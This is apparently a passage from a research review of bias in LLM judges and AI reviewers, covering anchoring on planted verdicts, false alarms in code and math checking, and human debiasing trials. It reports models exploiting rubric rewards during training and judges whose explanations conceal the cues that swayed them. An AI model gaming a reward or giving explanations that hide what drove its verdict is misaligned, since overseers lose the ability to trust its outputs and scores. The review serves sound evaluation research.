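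Scores fell for seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This is consistent with cues having less effect when the judge has something definite to check, but each category had only five texts.

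This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although anchoring should have had a much stronger effect at 1.0. Perhaps the judge mainly responded to the earlier rejection. On a summary, however, the size of the fall did depend on the earlier score. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed that dependence but left the overall fall about as large as before.

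The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on messages that human reviewers had sorted into three compliance categories. Of the messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 22 per cent when it didn't see the old label and 11 per cent when it did. Wrong labels also led it to change 17 of 167 correct verdicts to match them. The same warning that had failed to protect GPT-4.1 in the other task worked in this one, and accuracy no longer fell when the wrong labels were present.

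Newer models aren't clearly more resistant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias, and the median LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce. The figure was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o, both years older.

### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A guess-first evaluator explains its verdict after writing down a suspicion, so the explanation could justify the suspicion. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied a similar problem in five small open models. The models compared two paraphrases of the same summary. Each paraphrase had a false label naming either a language model or older software as its source. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts, even though the texts had stayed the same and neither was better.

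Under an alternative procedure, the models first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations. They could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores and verdicts on them alone. Only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts then changed. But this procedure also led the models to call most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. Ties were correct here because the summaries were equivalent, but a model that called every pair a tie would look just as stable. The main comparison doesn't establish how well the procedure works when one summary is better.

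Locking the notes would also preserve any mistake in them. If an evaluator's first note misreads a calculation, a verdict based only on the notes can't correct it, whereas an evaluator that guesses the flaw first can still look at the answer again.

A judge's explanation does not reliably show whether a cue influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), cues about who wrote an answer or when it was written changed judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations seldom mentioned them. Judges that did acknowledge a cue often still followed it.

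### Suspicions from outside and guesses of one's own

Following an outside cue can be reasonable. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that some work is sound, and an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time says it is faulty. If their errors are independent, the chance that the work is sound is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The judges in Brown and colleagues' study could not have known that the expert was fictional. They should have been far more than 90 per cent sure after counting 200 records in a database, but some deference to the expert made sense in less clear cases. An evaluator's own guess, unlike an expert's opinion, adds no new evidence.

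Deference may therefore explain many reversals that an evaluator's own guess would not produce. Human labellers found under-investigation or hallucination in 27 per cent of the harmful reversals they examined. If a judge's own guess caused only these kinds of reversal, the expert note's overall rate of 26 per cent would fall to about 7 per cent. This estimate is very rough, and it leaves out cases like the erhu, in which the judge reinterpreted the evidence without appealing to the expert.

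An evaluator's own guess could also be harder to resist than a planted one. Brown and colleagues always planted a verdict that contradicted the judge's own, which gave the judge a reason to doubt it. A failure guess is the evaluator's own first impression, so the evaluator lacks that reason for doubt. The guess also usually concerns something in the answer that looks suspicious, unlike an expert verdict made up by an experimenter.

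Liu and Gao's results suggest another risk. Before rereading, a guess-first evaluator may write down what looks sound as well as what looks wrong. In the example of the town's population, it might note that the answer "cites a relevant journal article" and then suspect the arithmetic. The suspicion is easy to check and might do no harm. But the note about the article is an assurance, and deepseek-chat was much less likely to check assurances.

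## Observed errors of AI reviewers told to find faults

Developers who use AI to review code or grade answers don't usually plant a cue, but they do tell the reviewer to look for faults. Several studies measure how often such reviewers report flaws that aren't there and how many real ones they miss. These reviewers come up with their own complaints, so they are closer to a guess-first evaluator than to a judge reacting to an expert's note. But the studies rarely record what a reviewer suspected before it looked, which makes the errors hard to explain.

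### Asking for an explanation and a repair

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a repair if the program failed. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs rejected, then the percentage of buggy programs accepted.

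| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

With the repair prompt, GPT-4o rejected the four buggy programs it had accepted with the plain prompt, but it also rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43. The reward gap that drives learning, J, would fall from 0.71 to 0.27. The size of the effect varied a lot, but all five models rejected more correct programs with the repair prompt than with the plain one on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation reduced false alarms in two models.

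Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. Of these, 48.2 per cent were based on a claim that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1 per cent were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2 per cent on a false claim about boundary conditions, such as using < instead of ≤, and 11.7 per cent on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

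### Strictness or confirmation

The repair prompt asked for the yes or no first, and for an explanation only after a no. The models invented reasons to justify verdicts they had already given, so this wasn't confirmation bias in which a model talks itself into a fault while explaining it. The longer prompt must have made the models stricter in some other way, perhaps because it mentioned faults and repairs so much.

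GPT-4o's explanations sometimes contradicted its verdicts. Another copy of GPT-4o checked for such contradictions and found 61. In 93 per cent of them, the first copy had rejected a program that its explanation then defended. A guess-first evaluator gives its verdict after its explanation, so it could drop its guess if the explanation contradicted it.

Signal detection theory separates strictness from the ability to tell good work from bad. If H is the share of faulty work a reviewer flags and F is the share of sound work it flags, then

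d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stricter reviewer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, going from the plain prompt to the repair prompt moves c from about −0.67 to −1.07, while d′ goes from 2.6 to 2.9. The rise in d′ depends on accepting one buggy program instead of four, so it could easily be chance. The increase in strictness is clearer because it also shows up in the false alarms.

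Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* that Jin and Chen changed the required output along with the task. In their own experiments, models checked solutions to mathematics problems and always answered in the same format. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 percentage points higher when it was told it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it was told it would have to repair it regardless. So the prospect of a repair can make a model stricter, though by far less than GPT-4o's 47 points.

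Their main experiment had a more surprising result. Before checking a solution, the model saw a record of itself checking and repairing a different one. This lowered false alarms in all three models they studied, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. The models became more lenient, with no detectable improvement in d′. In Ministral-3-14B, false alarms fell further when the earlier check had reported an error. Reporting one fault therefore doesn't necessarily make a model readier to report the next, at least when the next is in someone else's solution. (The study excluded two Gemma models that hardly responded to changes in wording, and one of those showed a small effect in the opposite direction.)

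### Catching more bugs and inventing more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms in CriticGPT, a long-obsolete model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of those programs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did.

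The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues repeatedly forced the model to quote a passage from the program and say what was wrong with it. They then chose the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favoured longer critiques, which caught more real problems but also contained more invented ones. Forcing the model to quote a passage commits it to a location before it has established that anything there is wrong, much as guessing the flaw first can. But that can't be the only cause of the trade-off, because models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

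Newer results on code review are less consistent. In March 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues concluded in *CR-Bench* that pressing a reviewer to find more bugs makes its comments noisier. By November, they had tested more models with three LLM judges and reported the opposite in *CR-Bench-v2*. The reviewers examined 174 proposed code changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. Some then got a further prompt to look for bugs they had missed and to keep a complaint when in doubt. Those reviewers found 3 to 13 percentage points more of the known defects, and the judges considered a larger share of their comments useful.

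That's encouraging for designs that read an answer twice, but a plausible false alarm could count as useful, because the judges were told to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The reviewers that looked twice also had stricter instructions the first time, to report only bugs they were certain of, and some of the improvement may have come from those instructions.

Even the best reviewers found only about a third of the known defects. The judges considered 78 per cent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, useful, yet it found only 8 per cent of the defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found about 40 per cent of the problems that human reviewers had raised.

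### False alarms in step-by-step checks

A model that checks a solution one step at a time has many chances to find fault. With reasoning switched off, the three models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri studied reported an error in 18.5, 23.2 and 69.1 per cent of solutions that people had verified as correct. Switching reasoning on cut the first two rates to about 6 per cent, but the third model didn't offer the option. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, but explaining the verdict afterwards didn't help in Jin and Chen's study, though the tasks were different.

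Some false alarms might be mistakes in the human labels. To check, one of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged that 41 were wrong, 8 were defensible but stricter readings, and 1 may have been a real error that the labels had missed. In one of the wrong ones, Ministral marked 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 as correct but flagged the "unit isolation" as inconsistent.

Telling a checker to be more critical apparently helps a stronger model find errors, but mostly makes a weaker one reject more correct solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for more criticism. On school-level problems, the critical prompt raised the share of correct solutions that Qwen3-1.7B rejected from 3.6 to 23.3 per cent, while the share of errors it located rose only from 17.9 to 22.2 per cent. On harder problems,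 the larger Qwen3-8B located 66.8 per cent of errors, up from 58.4, and rejected slightly fewer correct solutions.

AI reviewers also add requirements outside programming. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), AI judges looked for errors in mathematical descriptions of planning problems. One flagged 87 per cent of the faulty descriptions but also 53 per cent of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-flash did much better, flagging 92 per cent of the faulty descriptions and 20 per cent of the sound ones. A common false alarm was to insist that quantities be whole numbers when the problem allowed fractions, a requirement that makes sense for buses but not for litres of fuel.

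Gupta and Joshi conclude that language models checking answers generally lean towards accepting them. On one set of mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. The balance also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Another checker rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49 per cent of those to the hardest quarter, perhaps because it judged answers wrong when it could not follow them.

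### Why error counts rarely identify the cause

Researchers can't tell from error totals alone whether an evaluator is strict or is over-confirming its guess. They would need to know what the evaluator guessed, and then change the guess.

A reviewer's stated reasons don't settle the matter either, because it may have made them up afterwards. They can also be hard to classify. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy programs from HumanEval, its explanation matched the official bug type only 59 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was often right for the wrong reason. But in Jin and Chen's own example of a mismatch, GPT-4o correctly identified that a loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. This counted as a mismatch because GPT-4o described the fault as missing logic, whereas the official label was a misused value.

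Zhou and colleagues went further and tested a cause. They suspected that a checker leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes anything about that step. To test this, they recorded the model's internal activity at the paragraph break just before each check, and calculated

d = average activity before correct rejections − average activity before wrong acceptances.

Adding d to Qwen3-8B's activity at those breaks made it pass up to a third fewer faulty solutions as correct. A similar adjustment towards leniency reduced false alarms by up to 56.5 per cent. The adjustments changed the reasoning as well as the verdict. In one case, the model had repeated a solution's mistaken simplification of (x − 16 + 100) − 25. After the adjustment, it worked out the correct result, x + 59, and rejected the step.

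Of all the work on reviewers' errors, this experiment comes closest to showing that a model's early leaning can affect its later examination. But the leaning was a general tendency to accept or reject rather than a suspicion of a particular flaw, and applying the same adjustment everywhere reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The experiment supports the idea that a model can reason toward a verdict it already favours, but it doesn't show that writing down a guess creates such a leaning.

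### Rubrics as fixed lists of guesses

A rubric is a list of guesses, fixed in advance, about how an answer might fail. For example, the criterion "advises the user to see a doctor" is a guess that the answer might leave that advice out. Checklists didn't help students who read code with them, and in Liu and Gao's 30-pair pilot, a checklist led the auditor to pass more functions. Training is a harder test of a rubric because the model can learn what the rubric leaves out.

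Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An evaluator decided which criteria each answer met, and the answer earned the corresponding points. The researchers then compared those decisions with the decisions of three stronger models. At regular intervals they calculated

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria),

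where "newly credited" means that the evaluator had not credited the criterion at the previous checkpoint.

With the weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. The answers seem to have got worse, since the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. Part of the rise could also have come from the model running out of real improvements to make. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

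Evaluators sometimes missed flaws even where the rubric told them to look. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a statement that the answer only implied, or accepted material that was only on the same general topic as the criterion. These three mistakes were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed with the evaluator or the stage of training.

Even with the better evaluator, the trained model's answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. On medical questions, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

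Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent penalised things it shouldn't. Whoever writes such a rubric is mostly guessing what an answer will leave out. In the example of the town's population, an answer that cited the invented article would earn credit under a criterion that asks for a source.

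*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for a similar decline. Rubric rewards are usually a weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, so a model can make up for missing a vital point by collecting minor ones. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases to see what the reward would encourage. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

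Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark's rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by doctors from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, the fall was about a third smaller. Cutting the answers' length by 42 per cent made hardly any difference. The way the points are added up therefore matters, but Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the other two thirds.

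A guess-first evaluator can write new guesses for each answer, so it might guess that the urgent advice is buried on the second page even if no rubric mentions that problem. But it could also miss the same kind of flaw in every answer, and training would then exploit that in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from stronger models.

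### Adding criteria during training

If a model learns to avoid the listed flaws, developers can keep extending the list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that writes new rules against bad behaviour as it emerges in training. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a model to revise the rubric between stages of training. When a report on recent answers identifies a loophole, the model is prompted to change the wording that allowed it and add a penalty, which should be stronger if the trick has appeared before.

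In the earlier model of coverage, the guesses covered only 7 of the 31 flawed answers that earned the reward. If new criteria covered 12 of the other 24, coverage would recover from 0.23 to 19/31, or about 0.61. The evaluator would then find about 63 per cent of flaws instead of 36, assuming that it checked the new criteria as well as the old ones.

But something has to detect the new flaw first. A model that looks for loopholes in recent answers is also guessing what might be wrong, and it may miss the same flaws as the evaluator. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another method, which derives new criteria by comparing the trained model's answers with reference answers. This could reveal a difference that nobody had thought to look for, such as a sudden increase in citations.

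*RubricArmor* also points out that all such updates respond only to behaviour the model has already produced. Before training begins, its method simulates a model exploiting the rubric, then repairs the criteria that failed. This could close a loophole before it does damage, if the simulated model finds the same loopholes as the real one.

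## Trials of remedies in people and in AI evaluators

Psychologists have tested remedies for one-sided judgement since the 1970s. Many would be easy to turn into a prompt, but hardly anyone has tried them on an evaluator that tests its own guesses. The trials in people are still useful because they show which parts of a remedy make it effective and how it can go wrong.

### Reasons against one's own answer

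In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. On a second set of questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

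When people didn't list the reasons, they were right 62.9 per cent of the time and gave their answers an average probability of 72.0 per cent, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. When they listed them, they were right 66.9 per cent of the time and gave an average of 69.7 per cent, which cut the overconfidence to 2.8 points. The experiment is evidence that listing reasons makes confidence more realistic. The evidence that it also makes people right more often is weaker, because the rise in correct answers could be due to chance.

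A second experiment tested which reasons matter. Two hundred people chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Koriat and colleagues measured calibration as

C = Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of answers to which people gave the probability pᵢ, and fᵢ is the share of those answers that were right. Lower is better. Writing a reason for the answer made little difference (0.020 to 0.018), presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it improved calibration from 0.015 to 0.009.

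The people who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing the supporting reason influences the opposing one, since the reasons against were often just qualifications of it. But this group's score fell by 0.006, the same as in the group that wrote only a reason against, so I would not rely much on the difference. If the explanation is right, an evaluator asked for evidence on both sides of its guess might mostly give evidence for the guess, with a few caveats.

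People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 who had to write a reason against their answer wrote only or mostly reasons for it. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the total strength of their reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) but was practically unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it. Listing reasons seems to have made people less sure in general, without making them least sure where the contrary reasons were strongest. An evaluator that responded this way would report all its guesses with less confidence, when it should drop the wrong ones and keep the rest.

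Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether asking people to be fair is enough to correct their bias. In one of two experiments, people with firm views on capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite corrected the bias better than the instruction to be fair. It also did so in the other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

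The instruction about opposite results is useful because it gives people something specific to do. An evaluator that suspected an arithmetic error could ask whether it would still object to the missing intermediate figure if it had guessed that the arithmetic was right. This is close to asking how often sound answers omit the figure, a rate people tend to neglect.

Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value had less influence on experts who listed arguments against it. They propose that people given a value recall knowledge that fits it, and that looking for counterarguments makes them recall other knowledge as well. In a second study, the effects of the suggested value and of considering the opposite were additive, so the value may still somewhat influence a person who has argued against it.

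### Plausible alternatives and long lists

If an evaluator guesses that step 3 is wrong, considering the opposite means arguing that step 3 is right. That could prevent a false alarm about step 3, but it wouldn't reveal an error in step 7, whereas considering other possibilities might.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave about 300 students the case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Some students then had to explain why a taste for risk might make someone a better firefighter, others why it might make someone worse, and others why it might not matter. Everyone then rated the actual relationship between taste for risk and success as a firefighter from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

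The average rating was 8.24 among students who had explained nothing, 10.12 among those who had explained a positive relationship, and 5.87 among those who had explained a negative one. Simply explaining a possibility shifted their beliefs by about two points. This is worrying for guess-first evaluators, because they may explain how an answer could be wrong before they check whether it is.

Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average ratings were all between 8.24 and 8.93, close to those of the students who had explained nothing, whichever two relationships they explained. If they had averaged the two, those who explained a negative relationship and no relationship would have given about 7.0, but they gave 8.24 or 8.46, depending on the order. When they gave reasons for their ratings, they were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained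 as one they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second possibility prompts people to think of more possibilities on their own.

If language models did the same, asking an evaluator for one rival guess might help it notice flaws that neither guess covered. In the students, the second explanation removed the effect of the first but did not make their ratings accurate. The case histories contained no relationship between risk-taking and success, so the data supported a rating of 7. Students who had explained two relationships and students who had explained none both gave ratings above 7 on average.

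A further experiment found that the second possibility has to seem plausible. This may be why naming more suspects did not help O'Brien's participants.

Asking for many alternatives can make a bias worse. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in a review that considering other causes of an outcome can reduce hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. But in *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a past event could have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while listing ten increased it.

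Thinking of ten alternatives is difficult, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Other experiments have found the same reversal in people who keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was made up. Koriat and colleagues' results fit this pattern because people wrote only about three reasons per question, even though they were asked for every possible one.

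A language model can produce ten alternatives without obvious difficulty, so this mechanism may not apply to it, but another might. If an evaluator has to list ten possible flaws, most will probably be far-fetched, which could make its first guess look stronger. Developers could test this by asking the same evaluator for one, three or ten guesses and comparing how often it keeps a false first guess.

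### Competing hypotheses and hidden information

Intelligence analysts have a more structured way of considering alternatives. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, the analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst marks where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis, ignores evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

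This would work well on the calculation in the town population example. The missing intermediate figure fits both a right and a wrong calculation, so it would not count as evidence for either, and doing the multiplications would rule out an arithmetic error. But the table would draw attention to the false citation only if someone had included a column for it.

Trials of the method have been disappointing. In the experiment by Cheikes and colleagues, it reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

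A language model is more likely to fill in every cell, so the skipped steps may matter less. Counting conflicts is a deeper problem, because it gives a weak conflict as much weight as a decisive one and treats related pieces of evidence as independent. It also ignores how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis, which Bayes' rule takes into account.

Forensic scientists have tried to keep the expectation from forming. Under sequential unmasking, an examiner interprets the DNA from a crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. The examiner then receives further information in stages. In versions that allow revisions, the record shows what changed and when.

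Most of the evidence for sequential unmasking documents the bias it is meant to reduce. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave 17 examiners the DNA data from a real rape case without the background. The original examiners, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive. Laboratories have different standards, and this was a single case, so the background may not explain the whole disagreement. The study also didn't test sequential unmasking, since nobody received the information in stages.

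Hiding a guess from a language model is much easier than hiding it from a person, because a developer can start a new copy of the model that has never seen the guess. An evaluator could also solve the problem itself and record its result before reading the answer it has to judge.

### Training people to avoid the bias

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether people use what they learn about bias when nothing reminds them of it. Graduate business students in Paris played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game led them to make one-sided judgements, explained the bias, showed them how biased their choices had been, and gave them practice problems. One lesson was to test whether honey made a cake turn out well by baking the cake again without honey.

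In an apparently unrelated class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A graph of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. The students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, which was the worse choice, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 trained ones. The trained students were about 19 per cent less likely to race. The paper gives 29 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures. Those who had trained at least six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within the previous 11 days.

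The students picked their own training sessions, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The trained group scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after adjustment for those scores and for grades. It also appeared among the 50 students whose session was within a day of the class. Of these, 85.7 per cent of the untrained and 50.0 per cent of the trained chose to race.

A harder problem is that withdrawing was the right decision for every student, so training that made people more cautious in general would have had the same result. Sellier and colleagues checked that the students' confidence in their decisions didn't explain the effect, but a student can be confident in a cautious decision. A second case in which the obvious choice was correct would have tested this better. Developers who train an evaluator to doubt its guesses need a similar control, because if the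 guesses in its training examples are nearly always wrong, it may learn to drop correct ones too.

The trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the untrained ones (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. If training had the same effect on an evaluator, I would expect it to reduce false alarms more than missed flaws.

### Which error each remedy could reduce

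Developers have tested some remedies in AI evaluators, but mostly for other biases or with suspicions that came from someone else.

| Remedy | Error it could reduce | Main cost | Evidence from AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival guesses | Missed flaws, and false alarms if the rivals are plausible | Less attention for each guess | No direct trial; carried over from people |
| A case for the answer being sound | False alarms | Explaining away real flaws | No direct trial; carried over from people |
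| A second pass that never sees the guess | Both | Another full reading | No trial alongside a guess-led pass |
| Checking each claim in a separate call | False alarms | An extra call, or one per claim | Tested on planted claims |
| A panel | Either, depending on how it combines verdicts | One run per judge | Tested for other biases |
| Debate | Both, for points a debater raises | Several long arguments | Tested on answers, not on the judge's own guesses |
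| A reward for accuracy on both sound and faulty steps | Both | Labels for every step | Tested as part of one evaluator's training |

The prompts that made models state two rules or construct opposites belong with the first two remedies, but Jhaveri and colleagues tested them on hidden rules rather than finished work.

### Wider guesses and a written defence

An evaluator can cover more flaws by making more guesses or by making each guess less precise. The benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* gives some idea of how much more often a less precise guess is right. Six leading models tried to name the first mistake in failed software-engineering runs by AI agents. GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9 per cent of the time and came within three steps 48.7 per cent of the time.

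In the earlier model with invented detection rates, guessing first was worthwhile only if the guesses covered at least 43 per cent of flaws. A guess about one step would fall well short of that, and a guess covering seven consecutive steps would just reach it. With the wider guess, though, the evaluator would have to check more steps and would probably find a smaller share of the flaws the guess covered. GPT-5.5 had also read the whole run before naming a step. A wider guess is vaguer too, and vague suspicions seem to be harder for a judge to refute.

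Writing a case that the answer is sound has a different drawback, because it may lead the evaluator to dismiss real flaws. About 40 of every 100 facts that Wu and colleagues' critic suspected late in training were actually wrong. Suppose a written defence led an evaluator to drop half of the 60 false suspicions and a tenth of the 40 true ones. It would then report 66 flaws, 36 of them real, so the share of true reports would rise from 40 to 55 per cent. If it dropped half of both kinds, the share would stay at 40 per cent and it would miss more real flaws. Koriat and colleagues' correlations suggest that people's confidence changes more like the second case. Nobody seems to have measured which pattern an AI evaluator would follow.

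Asking a separate copy of the evaluator for the defence might help, because that copy wouldn't have started from the accusation. For example, it could simply be asked to work out 40,000 × 1.25, with no mention that anyone suspects a mistake.

### A second reader who never sees the guess

An independent pass is the only remedy here that keeps the guess from influencing a reader at all. It also gives the evaluator another chance to find a flaw elsewhere. Jiao and colleagues trained a version of their model in which no guess directed the second reading, and that version was slightly less accurate than the full model. They didn't run both kinds of reading and combine the results.

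How they are combined matters a great deal. Suppose a guess-led reader rejects 30 per cent of sound answers and accepts 31 per cent of flawed ones, while an independent reader rejects 15 per cent of sound answers and accepts 50 per cent of flawed ones. Suppose their errors are independent. In the last row of the table, a separate check overturns 80 per cent of wrong rejections and 10 per cent of correct ones. J is the gap in reward that drives learning.

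| Rule for rejecting an answer | Sound answers rejected (%) | Flawed answers accepted (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-led reader objects | 30 | 31 | 0.39 |
| Independent reader objects | 15 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Both object | 4.5 | 65.5 | 0.30 |
| Either objects | 40.5 | 15.5 | 0.44 |
| Either objects and a separate check agrees | 8 | 24 | 0.68 |

Requiring both readers to object nearly eliminates false alarms, but it discards so many real finds that J is lower than for either reader alone. The last rule does best because it starts with a wide search and applies a strict test only when there is something definite to check. The invented figure of 80 per cent is close to what Liu and Gao found when deepseek-chat checked false alarms separately, though the claims in their study were unusually easy to check. Two copies of the same model will also share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

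### Panels and debate

A panel has the same problem with agreement. Suppose each of three judges has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an unanticipated flaw. If their errors are independent, a majority will notice it only 10 per cent of the time, but at least one of them will notice it 49 per cent of the time. A majority vote that removes one judge's odd complaint will therefore also remove a real flaw that only one judge noticed. Pooling the complaints would keep that flaw, but it would also keep every judge's false alarms. If each judge had a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, 66 per cent of sound answers would attract at least one complaint, so the pooled complaints would need separate checks as well.

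*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites earlier findings that panels of varied models judged more reliably and that multi-agent systems amplified some biases. Judges from the same model family have similar training, so they may well make the same wrong guess about which step is flawed.

In a debate, one model can argue that the answer is flawed while another defends it, so the judge doesn't have to argue against its own suspicion. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the judge could not read. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without one, and human judges 88 and 60 per cent. Much of this gain could come from the debaters' quotations, which showed the judges text they could not otherwise see. An evaluator can read the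 answer it is judging, so debate would probably help it less.

A debate also directs the judge's attention to whatever the debaters bring up. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judges often ran only the tests already mentioned. If both sides argued about the town's arithmetic, the judge might settle that dispute correctly and never look at the citation.

### Bias mitigations compared in LLM judges

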